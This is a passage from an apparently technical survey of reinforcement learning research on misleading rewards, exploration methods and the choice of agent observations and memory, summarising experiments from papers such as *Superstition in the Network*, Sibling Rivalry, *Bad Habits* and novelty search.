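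In *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions* (2024), Jain, Kosaka and colleagues address a related problem in tasks such as dexterous manipulation, where the critic's estimate has several peaks. They train several actors, choose the action with the highest estimate, and optimize the actors against simpler approximations of the critic. *Acceleration of crystal structure relaxation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes poor results with TD3, a refinement of DDPG with the same actor update, to the deadlock. This explanation is plausible because the reward changed in steps, although it was not sparse, but the paper argues for the explanation without testing it.

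### Coins, flowers and bankers

Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019), in *"Superstition" in the Network*, trained agents on arcade games designed to mislead them. They used A2C, an actor–critic policy-gradient method, with the screen as the agents' only input. They trained five agents per game for five million frames each and compared them with six planning programs, which could simulate the game but had only 40 milliseconds per move.

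| Game | A2C's average score | Best planner's average score |
|---|---|---|
| DeceptiCoins, level 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| DeceptiCoins, level 2 | 3.79 | 4.0 |
| DeceptiCoins, level 3 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Invest | 69.6 | 190.1 |
| Flower | 228.9 | 605.0 |

DeceptiCoins offers two paths to the exit. One has coins close to the start, the other has more coins farther away, and the agent cannot switch after choosing. The levels present the same choice on larger and larger maps, and the added distance was enough to make A2C fail. It solved the smallest level, took several times longer to learn the second, and settled on the path with the nearby coins in the third.

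In Flower, a seed is worth nothing and a full-grown flower is worth 10 points. The agent's score rose as it learned where the flowers were, then fell as it began collecting them so quickly that they had no time to grow. An algorithm stuck at a local optimum of the total score would not have let the score fall. But A2C usually discounts later rewards, so frequent small rewards can count for more in its training objective than in the final score.

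In Invest, the agent can pay coins to three bankers and get more back later. Green turns 3 into 5 after 30 time steps, Red turns 7 into 15 after 60, and Blue turns 5 into 10 after 90. Untrained agents ran into all three by chance and scored fairly well. During training, they learned to avoid the immediate loss and gave up Blue, then Red, then Green. Eventually they returned to Green alone, which earns half as much per time step as Red.

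All five agents also learned to run to a far corner after paying Green and wait there before coming back. Bontrager and colleagues noticed that the run took about as long as the repayment, so the agent's position could serve as a timer. Adding a clock to the inputs might have made the run unnecessary. They used the games to find which rewards mislead A2C and did not test whether a clock, other features or a change in exploration would have helped.

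### A near reward against a far one

*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) isolates the effect of a decoy reward by running the same chain task with and without one. The right end of the chain gives a reward of 1, and a state in the left part can give a separate reward, the decoy. With the decoy present, three techniques that add rewards to speed up learning could fail or lead REINFORCE and Q-learning agents to worse policies.

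Separating exploration from the task reward has worked better. In *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues placed a small ball at one end of a long hallway. A goal near the start gave a reward of at most 0.1, and one at the far end gave a reward of 1. SAC and their method, DEEP, both found the near goal. SAC stayed there, while DEEP moved on to the far one. The paper does not state how many runs the hallway result is based on.

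DEEP trains two policies on the same stored experience. The task policy learns only from the true reward, and the exploration policy learns only from a bonus of 1/√N, where N measures how often the agent has tried similar actions in similar states. To act, the agent draws 64 candidate actions from the task policy and picks one at random, weighted by the exploration policy's probabilities. An action that has become very unlikely under the task policy will rarely be among the candidates, so the method needs a task policy that keeps some randomness, which SAC's entropy bonus provides.

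On sparse versions of four standard control tasks, with eight runs each, SAC learned much faster with DEEP than without it. When Whitney and colleagues instead added the bonus to the task reward, SAC did better on two of the tasks and worse on the other two. They also built a hallway that favours plain SAC, because its single tiny goal is so close to the start that random jitter reaches it sooner than a systematic search of the whole hallway does.

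In *Scheduled Intrinsic Drive*, Zhang, Wetzel and colleagues (2019) tested a similar separation in a 3D maze. The agent starts between two corridors. One contains apples worth 0.05 each, and the other has a single reward of 1 at the far end. Their program divides each episode into up to eight parts and, for each part, randomly chooses either a policy trained on the task reward or one trained to explore. The exploration policy earns a bonus for steps that sharply change what the agent is likely to see next, such as passing through a doorway.

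This agent found the large reward in all three runs. Agents that used the task reward alone, or added one of two standard exploration bonuses to it, did not find it reliably. Further comparisons suggest that scheduling is an important part of the remedy. With scheduling, agents using one of the standard bonuses also found the large reward, and those using the other improved, whereas adding any of the three bonuses to the task reward left agents more attracted to the apples. A policy that ignores apples for part of an episode can walk past them, and once it reaches the large reward, the task policy can learn from the stored experience. But scheduling is not always better. In a maze with very narrow exits and no apples, agents using one standard bonus solved the task in one of three runs when the bonus was added to the reward and in none when it was scheduled.

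A designer should also check that the far reward is worth more to the agent than the easy one. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 300 steps away is worth 0.049, less than one apple within reach, so an agent that stayed with the apples would be behaving optimally. *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (2026) finds a similar boundary in a model where the agent chooses how much to explore. Over most of the model's range, the average discounted reward has one peak at zero exploration and another at an intermediate rate. The intermediate peak is higher when the far reward is 5 at distance 10, or 2.5 at distance 5, but never exploring is best if the reward is too small or too distant.

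Changing the size of rewards during training can make this comparison less clear. Lee, Kim and colleagues (*Reward Inflation*, 2026) multiply each new reward by a slowly growing factor and leave stored rewards unchanged. This improved average results on a range of games and robot tasks, but they also note possible drawbacks when rewards are deceptive. At 2% growth per 100,000 steps, the factor reaches 4 after about seven million steps, and a new reward of 0.25 then counts as much as a stored reward of 1 from the start of training.

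### A distance reward and a wall

Designers often reward an agent for getting closer to the goal. *Keeping Your Distance* (Trott, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) shows how this can trap the agent. At the end of each episode, the agent receives 1 if it is at the goal and −d otherwise, where d is its straight-line distance from the goal. Reaching the goal still earns the highest reward. But if a wall stands between the agent and the goal, the agent has to move away from the goal to get around it, and moving away lowers the reward. This penalty depends on where the episode ends, so it does not cancel over an episode as the extra terms do in the safe form of shaping that Murphy describes.

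In a two-dimensional maze, PPO with the distance reward never reached the goal in five runs and always ended up in the same corridor at the top. Removing the distance reward did not solve the problem. A method that learns from sparse rewards by treating the places the agent reached as if they had been its goals succeeded in one run out of five. A curiosity bonus did about as poorly, and a novelty bonus never succeeded.

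Trott and colleagues' remedy, Sibling Rivalry, runs two episodes with the same start and goal. Each episode's endpoint becomes an "anti-goal" for the other. An episode that misses the goal receives

min(0, −distance to the goal + distance to the anti-goal)

Suppose one episode ends at the wall, 2 units from the goal. If its sibling ends 3 units from the goal and 1 unit from the first episode's endpoint, the sibling receives −2. If the sibling instead goes the long way round and ends 5 units from both points, it receives 0. The plain distance reward would rank these outcomes in the opposite order, at −3 and −5. The program also leaves the episode that ended closer to the goal out of the update, unless it reached the goal or the two endpoints are very close together, so the agent doesn't learn to repeat the trip to the wall.

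PPO with this change reached the goal in all five runs, both in this maze and in one with a simulated four-legged robot. The method requires repeating an episode with the same start and goal, which may be hard outside a simulator.

### One maze with four rewards

Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) ran the most systematic recent test, in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*. Their agent has to cross a grid along an invisible path. A step off the path sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same for the rest of the episode, so an agent with memory can learn from its mistakes. They trained six kinds of neural network with PPO, ten runs each, and changed only the reward and the exploration bonus.

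In the basic version, the agent receives 1 for reaching the end. The decoy version adds about 0.0008 each time the agent re-enters a tile. After discounting, these additions total at most about 0.07 over a full episode of 128 steps, while success on the last step is still worth at least 0.53. The penalty version instead subtracts 1/128 for each step off the path. A perfect agent never incurs this penalty, so the best policy is the same in all three versions.

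The table shows the share of test episodes that succeeded, without and with a bonus for observations that are unusual within the current episode.

| Network | Basic reward | With decoy | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 → 0.18 | 0.03 → 0.18 | 0.00 → 0.17 |
| LSTM | 0.14 → 0.17 | 0.06 → 0.18 | 0.00 → 0.17 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 → 0.34 | 0.02 → 0.34 | 0.00 → 0.31 |
| RetNet | 0.16 → 0.56 | 0.07 → 0.55 | 0.00 → 0.55 |
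| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 → 0.63 | 0.02 → 0.62 | 0.00 → 0.58 |
| No memory | 0.06 → 0.00 | 0.01 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 |

Without a bonus, the networks had little success, and the decoy and the penalty each eliminated most or all of it. The penalty works like a decoy because an untrained agent often steps off the path and rarely succeeds, so avoiding unknown tiles looks like the better choice. With the bonus, every network with memory succeeded about as often as it did with the basic reward.

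A fourth version gave a reward of 0.1 for each step of progress along the path. In this version, the networks with memory succeeded in 26% to 75% of episodes without any bonus. Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that what agents learn from a reward matters more than how often they receive it, since the decoy was designed to be as frequent as the progress reward. But the two rewards also differ in size by a factor of 128, so the comparison does not isolate what agents learn from them. Adding the same bonus to the progress reward lowered success for four of the five networks with memory.

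### Necessary steps that pay nothing

An agent can also fail because the steps it must learn earn no reward. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) defines a bottleneck as a smallest set of moves such that every route from the starting states to the goal uses at least one of them. A bottleneck has zero-incentive dynamics if none of its moves earns more reward than an ordinary move. The corridor has nine of these bottlenecks, one for each correct move before the last, and they would remain even if the designer removed the decoy.

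The share of moves that earn a reward is a poor measure of this difficulty. Molinghen and Lenaerts built a small grid in which 3 of 101 possible moves reach the goal and earn a reward. They then blocked up to four unrewarded moves, which raised the share of rewarded moves from 2.97% to as much as 3.09%, but a random agent reached the goal less often.

The main test is a cooperative game in which four agents must reach exits on the far side of coloured laser beams. An agent can safely block a beam of its own colour so that the others can pass, but it dies in a beam of another colour. Reaching an exit or collecting a gem gives a reward of 1, death gives −1, and blocking or crossing a beam gives 0. The experiment compared MASER and HAVEN, two methods designed to discover useful subgoals, with three general methods for training teams. Over 16 runs of four million steps, neither subgoal method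 did better than the simplest general method, which earlier work had found unable to complete the level. MASER, for example, looks for subgoals among states with high expected return, so it has little basis for selecting a subgoal that has never led to a reward. The penalty for death may have contributed to the failure by making beams look dangerous before the agents had learned to block them.

When Molinghen and Lenaerts rewarded each agent for its first crossing of each beam, all five methods solved the level. On a smaller map with two beams, they delayed this reward by zero to four steps and repeated each setting 30 times. The agents learned better when the reward came sooner, although the number of rewards was the same.

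### Sorting sparse tasks

*An Overview of Environmental Features that Impact Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Catacora Ocana, Capobianco and Nardi, 2023) lists nine properties of the environment that affect how agents learn from sparse rewards. The paper calls these properties "features", which here does not mean inputs to the agent.

Two properties of a task make learning easier. In a resettable task, the designer can start episodes in any state, and in a reversible one, the agent can always undo its moves. When a task has both, training can start the agent near the goal and gradually move the starting point back. A simulated robot arm learned this way to fit a ring on a peg and insert a key, tasks the same algorithm failed to learn without the changed starts.

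Other properties interfere with exploration bonuses:

- The agent may have to retrace its steps, for example to bring a key back to a door. In the first room of the game Montezuma's Revenge, one novelty bonus barely changed when the character held the key, which is small in the image, and the agent never left the room when it had a single life.
- The task may consist of several subtasks that the agent can practise in any order, with no signal when it completes one. It may then stay with whichever subtask has the highest bonus, or forget one skill while learning another. Molinghen and Lenaerts regard this as the same phenomenon as their unrewarded bottlenecks.
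- The scene may contain irrelevant movement, such as leaves in the wind. In one navigation task, a patch of random noise beside the image cut a curiosity-driven agent's success to 60%.

The remaining four are random outcomes, different actions with identical results, states that end the episode early, and layouts that change between episodes.

Decoys do not appear in this list. Catacora Ocana and colleagues call a task sparse when a random agent almost never receives a reward, whereas a decoy makes some reward easy to find. In the corridor, half of all random episodes earn the reward of 1. Their "distractors" are irrelevant moving objects, but other papers use the word for a small reward. The two problems need different remedies, because a novelty bonus can lead an agent away from a small reward but can also keep it watching random noise indefinitely.

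### Remedies that left the inputs unchanged

In most of these experiments, agents escaped the shortcut policy when the designer kept their inputs the same and changed something else, so poor features are not the only reason agents get trapped.

| Task | What freed the agent | Change to the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Stepping left on a line | A different actor update | None |
| Hallway with two goals | A separate exploration policy | None |
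| Apples against a large reward | Switching between two policies | None |
| Maze with a distance reward | Comparing pairs of episodes | Anti-goal added for the critic only |
| Invisible path with a decoy or penalty | A novelty bonus | None |
| Laser beams | Rewards for crossing | Countdowns since each crossing |

The task on the line is the clearest case in which better features were not necessary. Going left is correct in every position, so an agent with no state features could express the best policy.

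The apple experiment is less clear because Zhang and colleagues' two policies share the lower layers of one network. Training on the exploration bonus may therefore have improved the features that the task policy used, even though the images stayed the same. In the laser game, the rewarded agents also received countdowns that showed which beams they had crossed, so they differed from the unrewarded agents in two ways. The comparison between delays is more reliable because all of those agents had the countdowns.

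A remedy can also depend on well-chosen features that the agent doesn't receive. Whitney and colleagues' bonus requires a measure of which states are similar, and Trott and colleagues' reward requires a measure of distance. In *Environment Shaping in Reinforcement Learning using State Abstraction*, Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2020) have a designer group states that call for the same action and use the groups to rewrite the rewards, or even the results of actions, while the agent still sees the original states. They prove that a nearly optimal policy for the rewritten task is nearly optimal for the original one, provided the grouping is good enough.

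In the invisible-path maze with the decoy, the exploration bonus raised RetNet's success rate from 7% to 55%, but the rate for the network without memory fell from 1% to zero. That network visited more of the maze with the bonus but had no way to store where the path was, so exploration did not make up for the missing information.

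## Experiments that change what the agent observes and remembers

A new input can let the agent distinguish situations that look alike but need different actions. It can speed up learning about delayed rewards, even if the agent could act well without it. It can also supply much of the answer, as an arrow pointing to the goal would. To tell these effects apart, an experiment should keep the task and the reward fixed and change only what the agent observes or remembers.

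### A hidden state with a known best score

In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) built tasks in which the agent sees enough to work out the hidden state but must learn how. Each task is a finite automaton, a machine with a few states that updates its state after each symbol it reads. In the parity task, the symbols are 0 and 1, and the state records whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. At each step, the agent gets to choose the symbol with probability 1/2; otherwise, the environment picks it at random. The agent sees every symbol, whether it controls the current step, and how much time is left, but never the state. It receives a reward of 1 if the number of 1s is even at the end.

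Because the rules of the machine are known, the best possible success rate can be calculated exactly. The calculation, called the oracle, works backwards from the end. With no steps left, a state is worth 1 if it earns the reward and 0 if it doesn't. With r steps left, the value of state q is

V(q, r) = ½ × (highest V(q′, r − 1) the agent can choose) + ½ × (average V(q′, r − 1) over random symbols)

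where q′ is the next state. In the parity task, an agent that knows the state and controls the last step always succeeds. If the environment controls the last step, the agent succeeds half the time. The best success rate is therefore 0.75. Random play succeeds half the time, which is 0.67 of the best. The scores below are all fractions of the best possible in this sense.

Allchin also used a probe, a simple classifier used to predict the true state from the network's internal activity. The probe's score is how much its accuracy exceeds that of always guessing the most common state. When the same kind of recurrent network was trained directly on labelled states, it predicted them perfectly, even in sequences four times as long as those in training. Unlike the narrow networks in the superposition experiments, this network has enough capacity to represent everything the task requires.

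On parity, A2C scored 0.66, no better than random play, and the probe detected almost no information about the state. Training five times as long left the score at 0.67 in ten runs. PPO partly escaped the local optimum, scoring about 0.80 with large differences between runs, and the probe's gain was 0.13 to 0.20 out of a possible 0.46 or so. In a related task, mod-3, the symbols spell a binary number that must end up divisible by three. On that task, the longer training raised A2C's score from 0.51 to 0.95.

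Parity has no decoy, but it gives an untrained agent very little to learn from. A single random symbol makes even and odd equally likely, so an early action affects the average reward only if the agent controls every later step. With ten steps to go, the chance of that is 1 in 1,024. Allchin proves a bound of this kind for agents whose later choices do not react to what they see, and offers it as a possible explanation. The last action has a large effect, but the agent can choose it well only if it already tracks the parity.

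### A channel that is right one time in ten

In the mod-5 task, the binary number must end up divisible by five, and PPO often fails. Allchin added a channel that shows the agent one extra symbol at every step. The symbol gives the machine's current state with probability 0.1 and is random noise otherwise. In some runs, the program also trained the network to predict the channel's next symbol, using the prediction loss in the table.

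| Version of mod-5 | Runs | Score | Probe's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No channel | 3 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| No channel, separate experiment | 5 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Channel of pure noise, with prediction loss | 3 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Channel right 10% of the time, no loss | 5 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| Channel right 10% of the time, with loss | 5 | 0.93 | 0.47 |

The observation accounts for nearly all of the improvement in reward. It adds between 0.18 and 0.40, depending on the baseline, and the prediction loss adds another 0.03. The prediction loss matters more in episodes longer than any in training, where it raises the score from 0.61 to 0.80.

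The agent could already work out the state from past symbols, so the channel adds no new information. A single reading is right only 28% of the time (10%, plus a fifth of the remaining 90%), compared with 20% for a guess. The channel probably helps mainly by making learning easier. An agent that uses it even crudely does slightly better than chance, so the reward can begin to strengthen features that track the state.

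The score also rose, from 0.50 to 0.89, when Allchin kept the agent's inputs the same but added an action that leaves the state unchanged.

### High reward without the state

An agent might also earn a good reward through some shortcut without learning the state. To see how often this happens, Allchin trained PPO on 153 randomly generated automata. On 106 of them, the probe recovered less than half of what it could have. These agents, which had missed the state, usually did badly. Their median score was 0.48, and only two reached 0.85.

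Most of the failures came from automata in which, as in parity, no symbol leads from two different states to the same next state. The current state of such an automaton depends on the whole history of symbols, so the agent has to keep a running count. PPO failed to learn the state in 86 of 103 automata of this type and in 20 of the other 50, where the most recent symbols are often enough to determine the state.

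Other agents represented the state but still performed poorly. In a task where the sequence had to end in 1000, the probe decoded the state well, but the agent scored only 0.41. Adding the state to the inputs is unlikely to help such agents much.

The results for Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, were closer to the usual picture of a shortcut. It played an eight-step version of the counting task with seven states and controlled 80% of the steps. In this task, a policy with memory of only the last symbol can score 0.71, and one with memory of the last four can score 0.96. All six PPO runs plateaued for a time between 0.47 and 0.68. Five then climbed to 0.95 or higher, but four of those collapsed to below random play. Allchin probed two of the collapsed models and could still read the state from both, so they still had the feature behind the good policy even though they no longer followed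 it.

### Finding a cue and remembering it

Allchin's agents see every symbol whatever they do, but in other tasks the agent must first move to where it can see what it needs. Malegaonkar and colleagues, who ran the invisible-path experiments, also used a maze with an object near the start. The agent later reaches a T-junction and has to take the branch marked with the same object, so guessing succeeds half the time. They varied how much of the maze the agent could see and whether it received the exploration bonus.

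| Network | 3×3 view | 7×7 view | 3×3 view with bonus | 7×7 view with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| LSTM | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| RetNet | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| No memory | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

The wider view makes the object hard to miss, and it raised the first three networks from chance to about 0.7. The bonus raised them further without any change to the view, so the agents could have found the object with the narrow view but had not learned to look for it. The network without memory never did better than chance with either view, with or without the bonus. Mamba-2's drop with the bonus is within the variation between runs.

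In a third task, the program shows ten symbols on a fixed schedule and the agent has to repeat them in reverse order. The task requires no exploration, and the bonus changed no network's success rate by more than 8 percentage points. GRU and LSTM succeeded about 90% of the time, while RetNet, one of the two best networks on the invisible path, never succeeded. The effect of adding memory can therefore depend on the network and on what the task requires the agent to store.

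Malegaonkar and colleagues explain the different effects of the bonus by whether the reward can be reproduced without memory. On the invisible path, a rule that gives 1 at the goal reproduces the whole reward without any record of the path, so nothing directly rewards remembering it. They call such a reward structurally sparse. In a simplified version of the T-junction task, no rule can reproduce the reward without storing the object. The agent has to remember only that object, which most networks can do once the bonus has led them to it. There is much more to remember on the invisible path, so there the bonus mainly helps networks that can store a lot. This last claim rests on the experiments, because their theorem covers only the task in which the bonus has no effect.

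The agents that stopped exploring when each step off the path incurred a small penalty still acted quite randomly, but only among tiles they had found to be safe. A policy can therefore be highly random without exploring anything new. One of the two bonuses tested was worth 2.6 times the penalty per step and the other only 0.3 times, yet both got the agents to explore.

### Information the agent cannot do without

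*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) has agents cross grids while seeing only part of them. One task gives 1,000 for reaching the far corner, −1,000 for being caught by a patrolling robot and −1 for each step. The agent settled in its own corner, out of the robots' reach, and collected −100 per episode, while the best policy earns 991. When Carr and colleagues made the full state visible, REINFORCE quickly learned the best policy in all six tasks, including this one.

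They also tried something in between, a program that lists every state the agent might be in, given what it has seen and done. The program must be given the possible moves but not their probabilities. Agents that received this list learned faster on some tasks, but the list helped less than a shield, which blocks any action that could lead to disaster or a dead end.

In a maze of hidden traps, a shielded agent given only its ordinary observations did much better than an unshielded agent that also received the list of possible states and whether the shield would allow each action. The unshielded agent still had to learn what those inputs meant by falling into traps. An agent acting at random in this maze lasts about 12 steps without the shield but reaches the goal after about 47 steps with it, so a shielded agent experiences the reward from the beginning of training.

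*Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026) describes a simpler case of aliasing. An excavator that received only a depth map of the terrain succeeded less than 10% of the time, because the shape of the ground did not reliably show where the obstacles were. The full system also received a map that labelled the obstacles, and performed far better.

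Designers can also forget to give the agent a clock. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that if an agent cannot see the time remaining, the end of the episode looks like a random event that could happen in any state. Suppose a reward of 1 is one step away and a reward of 3 is several steps away, and taking either ends the episode. If the agent has time to reach the larger reward on only one visit in four, always trying for it earns 0.75 on average, so the best policy without a clock is to take the smaller reward every time. With a clock, the agent can take the larger one when there is time and the smaller one otherwise, which earns 1.5 on average.

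### Adding inputs separately and together

*Investigating the Impact of Observation Space Design Choices* (Hamilton, Dunlap and Hobbs, 2025) tested every combination of three added inputs, with ten PPO runs for each, whereas studies of inputs often remove one at a time from a full set. The agent flies a small spacecraft around a second one and tries to inspect 99 points on the second spacecraft's surface, each of which must be in sunlight when inspected. The agent earns 0.1 for each new point and loses reward for using fuel, so the reward is not sparse.

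All agents received their position and velocity. The added inputs were the number of points inspected so far, the angle of the sun, and the direction of the nearest group of uninspected points. An episode counted as a success only if the agent inspected all 99 points.

| Added inputs | Success rate | Total reward | Fuel use (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 8.00 | 13.6 |
| Count | 0.04 | 3.26 | 56.3 |
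| Sun angle | 0.16 | 7.55 | 8.2 |
| Direction | 0.58 | 8.21 | 9.5 |
| Count and sun angle | 0.00 | 3.22 | 52.8 |
| Count and direction | 0.28 | 8.70 | 4.8 |
| Sun angle and direction | 0.71 | 9.32 | 3.2 |
| All three | 0.48 | 8.98 | 5.2 |

The direction shows the agent where to go next, which is much of the solution. The sun angle removes some aliasing, because position and velocity do not show which points are lit. But the sun angle helped only when combined with the direction. Adding it alone cut the success rate from 0.83 to 0.16, while adding it to the direction raised the rate from 0.58 to 0.71.

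The agents with no added inputs had the highest success rate, which removing one input at a time from the full set would not have shown. Success falls from 0.48 with the full set to 0.28 without the sun angle and to zero without the direction, so those removals alone would make both inputs look essential. The agents with the sun angle and the direction earned the most reward and used about a quarter as much fuel as the agents with no added inputs, so which inputs look best also depends on the measure.

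The count lowered the success rate in all four comparisons, and the reason is unclear. The training schedule may have contributed. The program raised the penalty for using fuel only while agents were inspecting more than 90% of the points, and lowered it when they fell below 80%, so agents with different inputs could end up training on different rewards.

An added input may also make no difference. The agent in *MOON-RL* (2026) looks for engineering designs that balance several objectives, and it observes how well the current design meets them. Adding the design itself to the inputs did not improve the search on the one benchmark tested.

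### Information needed only during training

An agent can need an input to find a policy but barely need it to carry the policy out. *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery* (Terpin and D'Andrea, 2025) showed this with a cylinder in a tank of flowing water. The agent controlled the cylinder's rotation and tried to either increase or reduce its drag. It always received the measured drag, its last command and the motor speed, and in some runs it also received a live map of the flow behind the cylinder. Each condition had ten one-hour runs.

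| | With flow map | Without flow map |
|---|---|---|
| Agent rewarded for more drag | 25.5% increase | 1.8% increase |
| Agent rewarded for less drag | 32.4% reduction | 31.4% reduction |

Without the map, no run learned to increase drag substantially. Terpin and D'Andrea then recorded the successful agents' commands and replayed them without observations, and drag still rose by 23.2%. A fixed sequence of rotations is therefore nearly as good as a policy that observes the water, at least when each trial starts from similar conditions.

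The agent here receives a reward at every step, but the early rewards are misleading if it is trying to increase drag. In 94% of the analysed episodes, drag fell noticeably soon after the cylinder began to move, and this was just as common in episodes where it later rose and stayed high. An agent trying to reduce drag is therefore rewarded at once, while one trying to increase it has to accept a loss first, like the agents that had to pay the bankers before getting more back. The flow map may help by showing a change in the wake before the drag reflects it. This would make credit assignment easier, though the experiments do not test this explanation directly.

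Designers can give such information only to the critic, so that the agent doesn't need it after training. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning for Keypoint Positioning* (2026) tested this with a simulated robot arm that moves a point on a flexible cable. Learning improved when the critic received extra simulator data, and also when the cable's position was given relative to the robot's hand instead of its base. Combining the two changes worked best. Each version had only two runs, so the ranking is tentative. Hamilton and colleagues found that a similar change of reference frame made little difference for their spacecraft.

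### Features that a settled policy stops using

An agent may also learn to use a feature and later stop. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes a maze in which the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and then has to walk to the goal of the same colour at the far end. The right goal gives a reward of 1, the wrong goal −1, and each step −0.1. The agent always sees its location. It sees the signal only at the start but can remember it.

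At first the agent needs to remember the signal for the whole route. Once it has learned to take the upper path after green and the lower path after purple, it can tell from its location which signal it saw. A policy that uses only location then earns as much reward as one that remembers the signal, so training doesn't push the agent to keep remembering it. Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding, where the agent's own habits create a correlation that makes an incomplete set of features look sufficient.

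They tested for it by adding a patch of ice that pushes the agent from one path to the other. PPO agents did well on the icy maze early in training but got worse as their policies settled, until they could no longer choose the correct goal after slipping. DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning that trains on stored experience, kept performing well when it stored 100,000 steps. When it stored only 10,000, nearly all of them came from the settled policy, and it failed in the same way.

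More varied behaviour usually prevented this. DQN with the small store recovered when it continued to take 10% of its actions at random, and PPO recovered when random actions replaced 20% of the ones it chose. With the same noise, PPO still failed in a corridor where the agent collects a key at one end and opens a door at the other. The agent always has the key by the time it gets near the door, so it can ignore where it has been. If it starts an episode next to the door, it has to go back for the key, but the behaviour it has learned does not take it there.

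These agents already earn the best possible return in training, so they are not following shortcut policies. Their failure is closer to goal misgeneralisation. But the same process could make a shortcut harder to escape, because an agent that always takes a decoy does not need features that matter only on the other route. Suau and colleagues suggest that policy confounding early in training may prevent further improvement, but do not test this. In a third maze, the agents ignored a feature that was visible at every step, so better memory would not have been enough. If probing an agent after its policy has settled does not reveal a feature, the agent may still have learned that feature earlier.

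### How early goals affect later learning

The features an agent relies on also depend on what it learned to pursue first. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained PPO agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze. Twelve agents trained on a single goal, such as a red cross, and 96 trained on one goal and then another. Brown and Young then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, placing both objects in a maze and recording which one the agent reached first. The preferences were fairly consistent. A single score per object, similar to a chess rating, predicted the agent's preference in 90% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores, excluding near ties.

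Most agents relied more on shape than on colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. An agent trained on a red cross preferred other crosses to other red objects, but one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to other diamonds. Either feature was enough to find the goal in training, and the network relied mainly on the one it picked up more easily.

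The agent often kept its first-stage preferences after the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature even more and learned less about the new one. Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the values of the goal's features until the total reaches a target, T.

Suppose that all values start at zero and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a value of T/2 each. A red cross is then already worth T/2 because it is red. Training on the red cross adds the remaining T/2, which red and cross share equally, so red ends at 3T/4 and cross at T/4. An agent trained on the red cross alone would value cross at T/2. Reversing the two stages would give diamond the smaller value instead.

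The full model, which lets some features be easier to learn than others, predicted the preferred object in 88% of cases. Accuracy was 77% for a version that used only the last goal, and 87% for one that used both goals but ignored their order. An agent's first goal therefore has a large effect on what it later pursues, while the order of the goals usually matters little. Each agent was trained only once, so the overall patterns are more reliable than the result for any particular pair of goals.

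In these mazes, relying on an old feature did not hurt the agent's performance in training. It could do more harm when there is a decoy. If the agent already earns a steady reward by using features that lead to the decoy, a better feature added late in training may contribute little at first, and the agent may learn it slowly. A designer who adds a feature to an agent that is already stuck should therefore also train a new agent with that feature from the start. If only the new agent finds the better policy, the feature is useful and the old agent's training history is the obstacle.

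## Hand-made features in mazes, Atari and Tetris

Researchers spent years designing features by hand for simulated mazes, Atari games and Tetris. These features can determine what counts as new when the agent explores, or serve as the agent's inputs for choosing actions. Researchers have published scores for both uses. The scores date from 2002 to 2020 and are not current records, but some of the comparisons change only the features or only the algorithm, so they still show how much each change helped.

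### Novelty search

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) compares a misleading reward to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls both fingers outwards. To get free, the wearer must first push the fingers together, which looks like a step backwards, so a search that accepts only visible progress never does it.

Their method, novelty search, ignores the goal altogether. It is a form of evolutionary search, in which a program keeps a population of policies and repeatedly replaces some of them with randomly altered copies of others. Normally the program copies the policies that score best on the task. In novelty search, it copies those that do something new:

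1. The program runs each policy and summarises its behaviour in a few numbers, such as the position where a robot stopped.
2. It finds the k most similar behaviours in an archive of earlier ones and averages their distances from the new behaviour. This average is the novelty score.
3. It copies and alters the policies with the highest novelty scores, and adds new behaviours to the archive.

Suppose the goal is at (10, 0), just behind a wall, and three earlier robots stopped at (9, 0), (9, 1) and (8, 0). With k = 2, another robot that stops at (9, 0) gets a novelty score of 0.5, the average of 0 and 1. A robot that turns back and stops at (0, 0) gets 8.5. A reward based on distance from the goal would give them −1 and −10, which reverses the ranking.

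Novelty search produced robots that reached the goal in Lehman and Stanley's deceptive maze after significantly fewer trials than goal-driven search. In the method's first experiments, in 2008, it succeeded in nearly every attempt on the harder mazes, while goal-driven search almost always failed. Novelty search also produced two-legged walkers that went significantly farther than those from goal-driven search.

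The method is practical because many policies produce the same behaviour. Thousands of different networks may drive a robot into the same corner, and once that corner is in the archive, none of them scores well. The number of simple behaviours is also limited, so the search eventually reaches more complex ones.

The results depend on how the designer summarises behaviour. *Learning to Score Behaviors for Guided Policy Optimization* (Pacchiano, Parker-Holder et al., 2019) lists several options, including the final state, the sequence of actions and the total reward. In the ten-step corridor, total reward would be a poor choice. Agents that go wrong in the first and ninth cells both earn 0, so the novelty score would not favour the one that got farther. The final position distinguishes them. In a task with a key, however, an agent that fetches the key and returns to the start has the same final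 position as one that never moved.

### Go-Explore's archive of cells

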